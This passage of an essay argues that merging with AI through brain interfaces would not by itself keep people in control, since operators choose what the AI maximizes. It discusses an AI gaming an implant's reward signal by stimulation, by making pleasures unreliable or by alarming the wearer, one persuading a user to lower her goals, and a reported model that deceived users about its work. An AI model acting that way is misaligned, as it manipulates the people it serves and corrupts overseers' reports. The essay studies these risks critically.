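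In those experiments the animal controlled the pulse, but in 2002 Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues gave control to a person with a laptop. They stimulated the part of a rat's brain that receives touch from the whiskers, so the rat felt something on its left or right. If it turned that way, they stimulated a reward pathway. The rats learned to follow these cues through mazes, up ladders and over rubble. This is training in the full sense, because the reward pulses depended on the rat's behavior, changed its later behavior, and served the researchers' aim of steering it.

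The few human cases are disturbing and hard to interpret. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in psychiatric and neurological patients from the 1950s on and let some of them stimulate themselves. In 1963 he described a man who most often pressed a button that didn't feel especially good. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he was frustrated that he never quite could. In 1972, Charles Moan and Heath reported on a man who pressed a button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, as part of a now notorious experiment meant to change his homosexuality.

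In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial.

Berridge has argued that such electrodes may produce more wanting than pleasure, which would explain why people kept pressing buttons that never satisfied them. The cases involve only a handful of seriously ill patients, so they can't settle the question, but they show that a person can pursue stimulation despite serious harm to themselves. Most people with deep brain stimulators never experience anything like this.

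Yang and colleagues compare binge-watching recommended clips to animals stimulating their own brains, because neither meets a bodily need. The comparison is loose, since a video can reach the reward circuitry only through the eyes and ears, and viewers get bored. An electrode avoids both limits, but it requires brain surgery, so it is unlikely to become a consumer product.

### An AI that steers a worm

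An AI has already learned to steer a living animal by controlling some of its neurons. In 2024, Chenguang Li, Gabriel Kreiman and Sharad Ramanathan at Harvard connected a reinforcement-learning program to *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. They used worms genetically modified so that light switched particular neurons on or off. A camera tracked the worm, and the program chose when to turn on the light. The program earned a reward when the worm got closer to a target.

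The program first learned from recordings of worms under randomly timed light. It then guided worms to the target and found different strategies for different sets of neurons, including some whose response to light the researchers hadn't known in advance. It also guided worms to food in surroundings it hadn't trained on, while the worms used their own senses and reflexes to get around obstacles.

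The program steered the worms but didn't train them, by the definition used for feeds, because the experiment didn't show that they behaved differently once the light was off. The experiment is still a useful warning about writing signals to the brain. The program needed no theory of the worm's nervous system, only the ability to act on some neurons, measure the result and receive a reward for one result over another. The researchers rewarded it for leading worms to food, but they could have used the same method to reward it for leading them away.

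A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and light doesn't travel far through it. People would also need a genetic change or a transplant of modified cells, so this light-based method is further from a consumer device than electrodes are.

### Ultrasound and human learning

Ultrasound stimulation doesn't require surgery or genetic modification. A device on the scalp focuses sound waves through the skull onto a small region of the brain, and the effects can outlast the stimulation. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how two regions of the cortex contribute to learning.

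Each of their 29 volunteers came in for three sessions. In one, 80 seconds of ultrasound targeted the anterior insula. In another, it targeted the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people decide when to change course. The remaining session was a sham, with the sound of the device but no ultrasound. Afterward the volunteers played 320 rounds of a game in which they had to learn whether to press a button for each symbol. Some symbols offered a chance to win points and others a risk of losing them. The right response led to the better outcome 80% of the time.

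People playing this game readily learn that pressing a button brought a reward, but they are slow to learn that doing nothing brought a loss. This bias shrank after ultrasound to the insula. People also tend to repeat whatever they did when a symbol offered a chance to win, even if they won nothing, as if the symbol were itself a reward. This second bias grew after ultrasound to the cingulate.

If the cingulate effect carried over to phones, it might make people slower to stop tapping a badge that no longer led to anything good. But the experiment tested people only in the session after the stimulation. Stimulating either target left the basic learning rate and sensitivity to feedback unchanged.

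Another experiment did change a learning rate. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) aimed 80 seconds of ultrasound at the accumbens of 26 healthy adults. Over the next hour, the volunteers chose between symbols whose chances of paying out changed every 25 rounds. They were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice than in the sham session, and the effect was clearest about half an hour after the ultrasound. Their learning rate rose after rewards but not after disappointments. This didn't always help them, because they also repeated poor choices more often after a lucky win. Electrodes implanted in the accumbens affected the same features of learning.

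In the prediction-error rule, a higher learning rate means each reward changes the expectation more. Suppose ultrasound raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.75 (these numbers are invented). The first good video would then raise the expectation of the woman with the video app from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of 0.6. The ultrasound made the volunteers easier for the game to train, but it didn't train them itself, because it came before the game and didn't depend on what they did. A device that raised its wearer's learning rate before they opened an app would similarly make them easier for the app to train.

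Researchers can't yet reliably choose the direction of such effects. *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound* (Peng, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes the ultrasound used in its pilot with ten adults as suppressing the accumbens. Koutsoumpari and colleagues note that in earlier studies, the same ultrasound pattern inhibited some brain regions and excited another.

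Ultrasound is still the writing method closest to a consumer device. In both learning experiments, the researchers used an MRI scan of each volunteer's head to plan the beam's path through the skull. A headset would have to work without that planning or have it built in. Medical evidence is also thin. *Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation as an Emerging Treatment for Substance use Disorder*, a 2026 review, cites an earlier survey of the clinical research that found ten human studies in total on depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and addiction.

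### One implant, three objectives

Suppose these problems are solved, and a woman wears an implant that reads a reward signal from her brain. An AI suggests how she might spend her free evenings. The implant and the AI stay the same, and the operator chooses only what the AI maximizes. Some invented scores for three evenings show how much depends on that choice:

| Evening | Minutes of use | Average brain signal (0 to 1) | Her judgment a week later (0 to 10) |
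|---|---|---|---|
| Watching short clips | 120 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Playing a game with random prizes | 60 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Dinner with a friend, which the AI arranges | 5 | 0.6 | 9 |

An AI rewarded for the minutes she spends suggests the clips, one rewarded for the brain signal suggests the game, and one rewarded for her later judgment suggests the dinner. The brain signal is better than minutes in one respect, because it registers that dinner was more rewarding than the clips. But it still leads the AI to suggest the game over the dinner, so reading reward directly does not solve the problem of serving the wearer, though many people would expect it to.

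But the AI gets its reward from the signal, whether or not her life is going well. The signal might track bursts of dopamine, which on the standard account follow prediction errors. A friend's visit that reliably brings a reward of 1 soon produces no error, while a game that gives a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise keeps producing errors of +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out over time. However, dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so a drop in firing is harder to detect than a burst. If the implant registers only the bursts, the AI gets an average reward of 0.25 per round from the game and nothing from the friend's visits, so it would gain by making her pleasures less reliable.

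Now suppose that the implant can also stimulate her brain. The signal becomes

signal = response to her evening + response to stimulation + measurement error

The AI can raise any of the three terms. If stimulation alone can push the signal to its maximum, the AI doesn't need dinner, the game or the clips. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments like Olds and Milner's, except that here the AI presses the lever and the woman has the electrode. Forbidding the AI to stimulate her would block the most direct route, but the AI could still learn which sights and sounds set off the signal, or which ones fool the sensor. For example, if the implant mistook alarm for excitement, the AI would learn to alarm her.

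Experiments that use the brain's error signals to train robots mostly avoid this problem, because a robot arm has few ways to affect the volunteer other than moving correctly, whereas an AI that arranges someone's evenings can affect that person in many ways.

Her judgment a week later is harder to exploit, since a burst of excitement counts only if she is still glad of the evening afterward. But the AI gets only one such rating per evening, seven days late, while the implant could supply thousands of readings an hour. If stimulation has changed what she wants, she may also approve of evenings she would once have refused. The operator should therefore ask her in advance too, and collect her judgments after a period without stimulation.

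The brain signal would still be useful under this objective. The AI could learn how her readings from an evening relate to her judgment a week later, and use them as early evidence of how well it did. For example, it might find that a high signal followed by a restless night usually means she will regret the evening. The operator would have to keep asking for her actual judgment, because an AI rewarded for a predicted judgment could learn to exploit errors in the prediction.

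### Rules on neural data

Most rules on neural data concern who may collect brain recordings and what they may do with them. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells headsets that record electrical activity in the brain, to delete a former senator's data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before they process this data, while Californians can tell a company to limit how it uses the data. Montana and Connecticut also passed laws covering neural data in 2025.

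These laws don't specify what an AI may be optimized for. A woman who agrees to let a company use her brain recordings for "personalization" may have agreed to an AI that maximizes her reward signal. California's definition also leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information, so if a company estimates her cravings from her clicks, that estimate isn't neural data.

Medical regulators judge whether a device is safe and works for its intended use, but many consumer products make no medical claims. The number of consumer neurotechnology companies rose from 41 in 2014 to 153 in 2024, according to CFG's *Promise and peril*, and more than a third of them sell wellness products for purposes such as sleep, stress or focus. The EU applies its medical device rules to some brain stimulators without a medical purpose, but the wording covers electrical currents and magnetic or electromagnetic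 fields. Ultrasound is a pressure wave, so a mood headset that used it might not be covered.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting objectives. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect, and the act's introductory text mentions brain interfaces as a possible means of such manipulation. The ban could apply to an AI that learned to drive the reward signal of someone wearing a brain interface. But a regulator would have to show that significant harm had occurred or was likely, which would be easier if the wearer had stopped eating than if they were losing an hour of sleep every night.

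UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The European Commission's request that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" goes further toward regulating what a system optimizes for than any of the neural-data laws. But the request is based on the Digital Services Act, and an implant that only connected its wearer to a private AI assistant might not count as an online platform under that law.

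## The argument that reversed training undermines merging

Hardly any law limits what an implant's AI may maximize, so the operator would mostly decide. That is awkward for the claim that merging keeps people in control, because the claim relies on human drives doing the deciding. As an argument, the difficulty has four premises:

1. Advocates say that merging would keep humans in control because AI would serve people as the cortex serves their drives.
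2. The cortex serves those drives because signals from them train it.
3. Operators train widely used AI to meet their own metrics, and that AI in turn trains its users.
4. A closer link carries more influence in both directions, and it doesn't change who sets the objective.

It follows that merging doesn't by itself give people control of AI, and that it may reduce the control they have.

This conclusion is compatible with medical implants and with a merger on better terms than today's products offer. The evidence for the third premise is stronger for posting than for scrolling or chatbots.

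### What Altman and Musk have conceded

Two of the best-known advocates of merging have said things close to the third premise. In his 2017 essay "The Merge," Altman wrote that the merge had already started, that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when," and that feeds determine how people feel. He said that the algorithms optimize "for what their creators tell them to optimize for" and that he found them very hard to resist. In a footnote, he described chasing "the dual dopamine hits of likes and outrage." He was describing both an objective set by someone else and a user whose habits had changed to suit it.

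In the same essay, Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario." He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should form one team whose members care about everyone's well-being. But by his own account, people and feeds were already closely linked in 2017, and the link hadn't made the feeds serve anyone's well-being.

Eight years later, Altman was blunter about feeds. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, he gives them as an example of misaligned AI. He writes that they understand short-term preferences very well but work by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference." He expects that some people will eventually "plug in" to brain interfaces, but merging isn't part of the plan he sketches for a good outcome. That plan is to first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI to act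 on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

Musk has conceded about as much. In June 2024, Twitter's cofounder Jack Dorsey told an audience in Oslo that "we are being programmed" by feeds, which present certain things as interesting and then learn from how people respond. Musk replied, "Yeah, Jack is right" (Hetzner, 2024, *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people*). Dorsey had also warned against depending on any one chief executive's AI, but Hetzner doubts that Musk meant to endorse that part.

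Musk's post about AI one-shotting the human limbic system, which Telecomlive's *Elon Musk’s bizarre prediction for future* dates to August 21, 2025, is harder to reconcile with his three-layer picture. In that picture, the limbic system is the source of will and the machine carries it out. A machine that can knock out the limbic system with one blow is no longer carrying out its will. The post was partly a joke, and Musk didn't explain it, so it is best read as a sign of what he finds obvious rather than as a considered theory.

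Either man could fairly reply that he was talking about existing products and that a merger would be different. But something other than closeness would then have to make it different.

### Scaffolding that serves someone else

In 1998, long before companion apps, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who looks everything up in a notebook, and argued that the notebook was part of his mind. Most of the literature that followed was optimistic about such tools. Timms and Spurrett are less optimistic in *Hostile Scaffolding*. They define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. A wall calendar is benign scaffolding because it makes planning easier for its user. Scaffolding is hostile if it undermines its user's interests and serves someone else's.

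Timms and Spurrett say that a bad tool is hostile only if whoever benefits from it is "in the loop." Suppose a man spends so long arranging a lovely planner that a competitor overtakes him. The competitor benefits, but the planner is hostile only if the competitor played a part, for example by recommending it in the hope that it would waste the man's time. This requirement is close to the third condition for training.

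The main example is the slot machine. On the old mechanical machines, players could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. In later machines, a random number generator picks the result and the reels only display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 stops, one of them the jackpot symbol. Judging by the display, the chance of a jackpot is 1 in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20). If the generator instead picks from 64 possibilities per reel, and only one of them leads to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 262,144 (64 × 64 × 64). According to a 1984 patent for this method, the machine should be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has. The trick works only on people who rely on the reels to judge whether to go on playing, and people have to rely on a good tool in the same way for it to be useful.

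Casinos also track individual players. In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system to predict each gambler's "pain point," the loss at which that gambler would quit, and to send over a "Luck Ambassador" with a voucher just before it. The best customers disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to a less noticeable intervention, credits that appear on the machine itself. An implant could make such interventions even harder to notice than any slot machine could.

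The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that such tampering would become common. An enemy might alter Otto's notebook, but nobody would alter the maps in a subway station to mislead one passenger, because it would be expensive and other passengers would notice. Timms and Spurrett answer that casinos and apps control the whole environment and can track each customer through it, which makes tampering profitable. A personal AI is closer to Otto's notebook than to the subway map, because nobody else reads it.

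They also reject the reply that gamblers play voluntarily. Someone who goes to a casino for fun, ready to lose some money, still has to decide when to stop, and at that moment the casino's interests and the player's diverge.

This argument is not hostile to extended minds. In *Introduction*, Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025) introduce papers on the harms of tools that extend the mind, and they agree with their contributors that tools and practices outside the brain do people a great deal of good. Spurrett's *On Hostile and Oppressive Affective Technologies* describes how cigarette makers refined their product until it changed, for the worse, how people consume nicotine.

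### Does the cortex really serve the drives?

The first premise describes only one reason to merge. *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay from Hyperdimensional, supports merging on the grounds that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the flood of information AI will bring. Someone who wants to merge for speed doesn't need Musk's analogy. This objection is valid, and it limits the argument to the claim about control. But being able to keep up with an AI doesn't mean being able to direct it.

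The second premise faces a more interesting objection, which is that people often find ways around their drives. For example, dieters hide the biscuits and couples use contraception. Both behaviors would be hard to explain if the cortex only did what deeper signals had trained it to do.

This objection is right about brains, but it weakens the case for merging more than the case against it. If the cortex can override drives that have been training it since birth, an AI far more capable than both might override its users' wishes. It could manage those wishes as a dieter manages hunger, in order to pursue some other goal.

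Musk might answer that dieting is limbic too, since the dieter wants to be attractive or stay alive. But if every goal counts as limbic, the cortex serves the limbic system by definition, so the analogy gives no reason to expect AI to serve anyone.

A competing explanation for why the cortex serves the rest of the brain is that both depend on one body and carry the same genes, so a cortex that let the body starve would die with it. An advocate could say that merging would tie the survival of people and AI together in the same way.

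Shared fate may well be part of why the cortex behaves as it does, but a brain interface probably wouldn't tie the fate of an AI, or the company behind it, to that of the user. A company with ten million customers loses very little when one of them has a bad year, and its model keeps running for the others. Physical closeness doesn't create common interests either. Timms and Spurrett describe a virus that infects the caterpillars of the moth *Lymantria dispar*. Healthy caterpillars hide in the bark or climb down to the soil, but infected ones climb up the tree, die there and liquefy, which releases the virus. That virus is at least as close to its caterpillar as any brain implant could be to its user.

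### Whether paid assistants are different

Feeds and companion apps may be a poor guide to an assistant that people pay for. OpenAI makes this objection in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying that it doesn't want to hold people's attention and cares more about whether they leave having done what they came for. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it says, reasoning that people who get real help will want to subscribe.

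This point has considerable merit. People don't want to spend more time using tax software, and a customer who pays a flat fee costs the operator more with every hour of use, so the operator has little reason to maximize engagement as TikTok does.

OpenAI also says that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Returning can be a sign of usefulness, but someone might also come back every day because she no longer trusts herself to send an email unaided, and her visits would look the same as those of someone who has a new problem to solve each day. In the British trial of warm chatbots, people became more attached to the chatbots while finding them less engaging, so returning isn't reliable evidence that a chatbot serves people well.

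The philosopher Émile Torres worries mainly about dependence. Torres (2026) reports in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that about two-thirds of a class of 350 students raised their hands when asked whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment. Torres thinks that students who hand their critical thinking over to AI are already merging with it, and that losing access might feel to them like a reversible form of brain damage. The show of hands is weak evidence, because many students could have had the same classmate in mind. It also doesn't show that anybody designed the chatbot to create dependence, which the third premise requires.

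The objection therefore partly holds. It is plausible that paid AI assistants train their users to suit the operator, but researchers have barely tested this.

### Human institutions train people too

If outside training were enough to destroy a person's control, nobody would ever have had any, because everyone is trained by others. Schools teach children to want gold stars, and armies, churches, employers and parents all reward some behaviors and discourage others, often for their own purposes.

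The argument does need that correction. Teachers and friends help shape even a person's considered preferences, so an AI has no untrained human will to serve. The complaint against an operator therefore can't simply be that it influences people.

But people already judge institutions by how they use their influence. A school and a cult both shape their members, but a cult is alarming because it puts the leader's interests first, and its members hear little from outside and lose everyone they know if they leave. A schoolchild goes home to parents who may think the teacher is wrong. An assistant that handled someone's mail, news, shopping and companionship could influence all of those parts of their life at once, with no colleague or parent watching.

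AI can also adapt far faster. A school may need years to find out whether a new method works, and then it uses that method on the whole class. An AI operator can test a change in a couple of weeks and tailor it to each user. The objection shows that being trained is normal, so the remaining dispute is over the terms of the training.

### What a faster link could carry

The best objection to the fourth premise is that a fast link to the brain might reveal desires that clicks don't. Hyperdimensional suggests that an AI with enough brain data could "articulate a user's desires better than a user can." The essay's example is a piece of writing that someone has in mind but hasn't worked out, with connections they are only dimly aware of. Much the same might be true of the kitchen a woman wants but can't draw.

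The objection still holds for wishes of that kind, since describing a kitchen in words is slow. But it doesn't explain why today's AI so often ignores people's considered preferences, which take very little bandwidth to express. Suppose a woman rates ten things she did today on a scale from 0 to 10. Each rating is one of 11 numbers, or about 3.5 bits of information, so all ten come to about 35 bits. Even at Musk's estimate of less than one bit per second, that is well within a day's output. Operators could collect these ratings through a phone now. Most of the difficulty is in getting them to ask, and to give the answers more weight than clicks.

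The link also can't read considered preferences that haven't formed yet. A person may reconsider an angry impulse an hour later, but a faster link delivers the impulse sooner.

It is also unclear whose account of her desires should take priority when hers conflicts with the AI's. If hers does, the system still depends on her stopping to think, but if the AI's does, she has lost the control that merging was meant to preserve.

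The other half of the fourth premise is that influence would grow in both directions. This holds even for an implant that only reads brain activity, because the AI could still influence its wearer through what she sees and hears.

### Whether people could leave

People who dislike a product can stop using it, so an operator that treats its users badly enough will lose them. This protects users only when staying is worse for them than leaving. Suppose an assistant is worth 10 to a woman and a rival's would be worth the same, but she would lose 4 by moving her records and accounts. The operator can let its assistant's value to her fall to just above 6 without giving her a reason to switch. If switching means brain surgery, and she would lose 9 by having it, the value can fall to just above 1. She might even keep an implant that was doing her some harm, if removing it seemed worse.

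Leaving is also harder when everyone else stays. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user among American college students wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks while others kept using it. The same users would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up. The same could happen with merging if people felt they had to plug in because their colleagues had.

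Hyperdimensional supports the merge but hopes people will be able to opt out, and doubts that market forces alone will make this possible. Dorsey proposes a marketplace of algorithms that people could switch between at any moment. He thinks publishing an algorithm's code isn't enough, since nobody can predict what it will show and the company can change it at any time.

So the freedom to leave is a real safeguard for someone with a phone, and the closer the link, the weaker it gets.

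### What a merger would need

For training to run from the person to the AI, as Musk's picture requires, a merger would have to meet four conditions:

1. The person's considered judgment sets the signal that trains the AI.
2. The operator doesn't profit from changing that judgment.
3. The person can inspect what the AI does, and can leave at a bearable cost.
4. The AI has only restricted write access to the brain.

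If the cortex serves the brain's drives because those drives train it, then by analogy an AI will serve a person's judgment only if that judgment trains it.

This isn't enough on its own. Suppose a woman wants to spend five hours a week writing, and the AI's score is 10 minus the gap between the hours she wants and the hours she manages. She manages two, so the score is 7. The AI can raise it to 10 by helping her find three more hours, or by persuading her that two hours is plenty. Persuading her may well be easier. If the operator also earns money from whatever she does with the other three hours, it has no reason to fix the flaw and some reason to leave it alone. This is why the second condition is needed. Scoring the AI against goals she recorded earlier would also help, provided she could revise them without the AI's involvement.

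She can't rely on either condition unless she can check it, and an operator has more reason to keep its promises if she can leave when it breaks them.

Write access to the brain needs its own limit because it can defeat all the other protections. Once the AI had stimulated a user's reward circuitry, she would be inspecting its behavior with a brain it had altered. For people who need stimulation for medical reasons, a doctor could control the settings, and the AI that learns from the patient's approval should have no way to change them.

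Her own preferences may be an obstacle too. The newsletter jasmi.news notes that people say they want to escape their echo chambers but balk at posts from the other side, and argues that most people choose an AI that indulges them, "consciously or not." If that is right, customer demand alone won't lead companies to meet the first condition. Customers would have to choose an AI that meets it after some reflection, then keep using that AI even when their impulse is to switch to one that indulges them.

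Even a merger that met all four conditions could go wrong. The AI might misunderstand her judgment, or persuade her of something false with ordinary words. The conditions determine the direction of training, but they don't guarantee that a much more capable learner will learn the right lesson.

An assistant on a phone could meet all four conditions without a brain interface, and an implant could still fail every one of them. An implant might read certain wishes more clearly, but it would be harder to stop using.

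### Who pays, and for what

Whether an operator profits from changing its users depends largely on how it earns money. Suppose computing costs $0.40 for each hour that someone uses an assistant. The operator could show ads worth $0.60 an hour, charge $20 a month, or take 3% of whatever the user buys through the assistant. With these invented numbers, its monthly profit from one user would be:

| Source of income | 10 hours of use, $200 of purchases | 40 hours, $200 of purchases | 10 hours, $800 of purchases |
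|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | $2 | $8 | $2 |
| Subscription | $16 | $4 | $16 |
| Sales fee | $2 | −$10 | $20 |

An ad-funded device does worst on the four conditions. The operator gains from longer use, and advertisers pay to change what people want. Meta already does something like this in a milder form, using people's conversations with its chatbot, including those through its smart glasses, to target ads. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) feared that the chatbot might start nudging people to disclose whatever makes them easier to target. If an implant were funded this way, advertisers' money would influence the reward signal itself.

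When a device is sold by subscription, extra hours of use cost the operator money, so the ideal customer pays every month and uses the device very little. The operator has no incentive to keep her watching, but it still gains if she believes she can't manage without the device, or if canceling is unpleasant. A subscription could satisfy the first condition if customers insisted on it, and it partly satisfies the second.

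In principle, the best option is an open model that runs on the wearer's own computer, because no operator collects her data or profits from her habits. She can also log everything the model does, refuse updates and replace it when she likes. But somebody else still trained it, and she can't work out its objective by inspecting its billions of parameters. If the developer trained it on user approval, it will flatter her offline too.

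Owning the model also doesn't protect a user from her own impulses, because she could retrain it on whatever pleased her in the moment. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus controlled the dial herself, and that didn't help her. A local model therefore makes it possible to meet the first condition but doesn't ensure it.

She would also depend on companies willing to publish their models. Meta was long the best-known American company to do so, but it moved away from that strategy with Muse Spark, as *Life After Llama* reports.

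Torres asks who will own the computers on which merged minds run, and predicts that the rich will keep the merge to themselves. The question is good, but the prediction seems doubtful. Companies that earn money per user have a strong incentive to connect as many people as they can, though they will probably keep ownership of the computers.

### Dots and Muse

Personal agents are the closest thing to a third layer that people can use today. They act for their users across many accounts, often without a specific request.

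OpenAI's agents, called Dots, became available to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2, 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts a user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before anyone asks. A Dot might notice that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's new wallet also need the user's approval.

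Approving a refund is much closer to a considered judgment than clicking on a video is. OpenAI also tests whether its agents complete errands, such as ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, which is a better target than the time users spend. But OpenAI, not the user, decides how approvals and completed errands count in training.

Any agent that reports on its own work is hard to inspect. In September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI was right to withdraw the model, and the case shows why users need a record that the agent doesn't write.

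The business model may also change. Altman has said people should expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday," and it is hard to imagine billions of people paying $20 a month. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, so the company will be under pressure to find other income.

Meta's agent, Muse, is free for most purposes. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in its first six weeks, and a quarter of them use it daily. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that shopping is the most common use and that the average purchase is over $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps.

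On the second condition, a fee on each order is worse than a subscription. Meta's promotional picture shows Muse pointing out that Halloween is coming up and offering to order costumes. That helps a parent who had forgotten, but another parent might otherwise have made a costume at home from an old sheet. Meta would earn a fee only if the parent ordered. Charging every seller the same percentage would remove Meta's incentive to favor one shop over another, but Meta would still have an incentive to encourage buying.

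Muse does better on inspection. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an audit trail of every action and separate permissions for reading from and writing to a user's accounts. A second system, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse, and Meta (2026) says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. These are serious protections against an agent emptying a bank account. As described, though, Sentinel checks whether an action is safe, not whether the user needed the costumes.

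Meta also promises to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is currently a policy rather than something built into the system, so Meta could change it. By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, although Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that users can turn this off.

Both companies' agents meet the fourth condition because they work through screens and speakers and cannot write to anyone's brain. Meta is working on a confidential version of Muse that would keep the company from seeing what happens in a user's workspace, though Meta would still collect its fee for the costumes.
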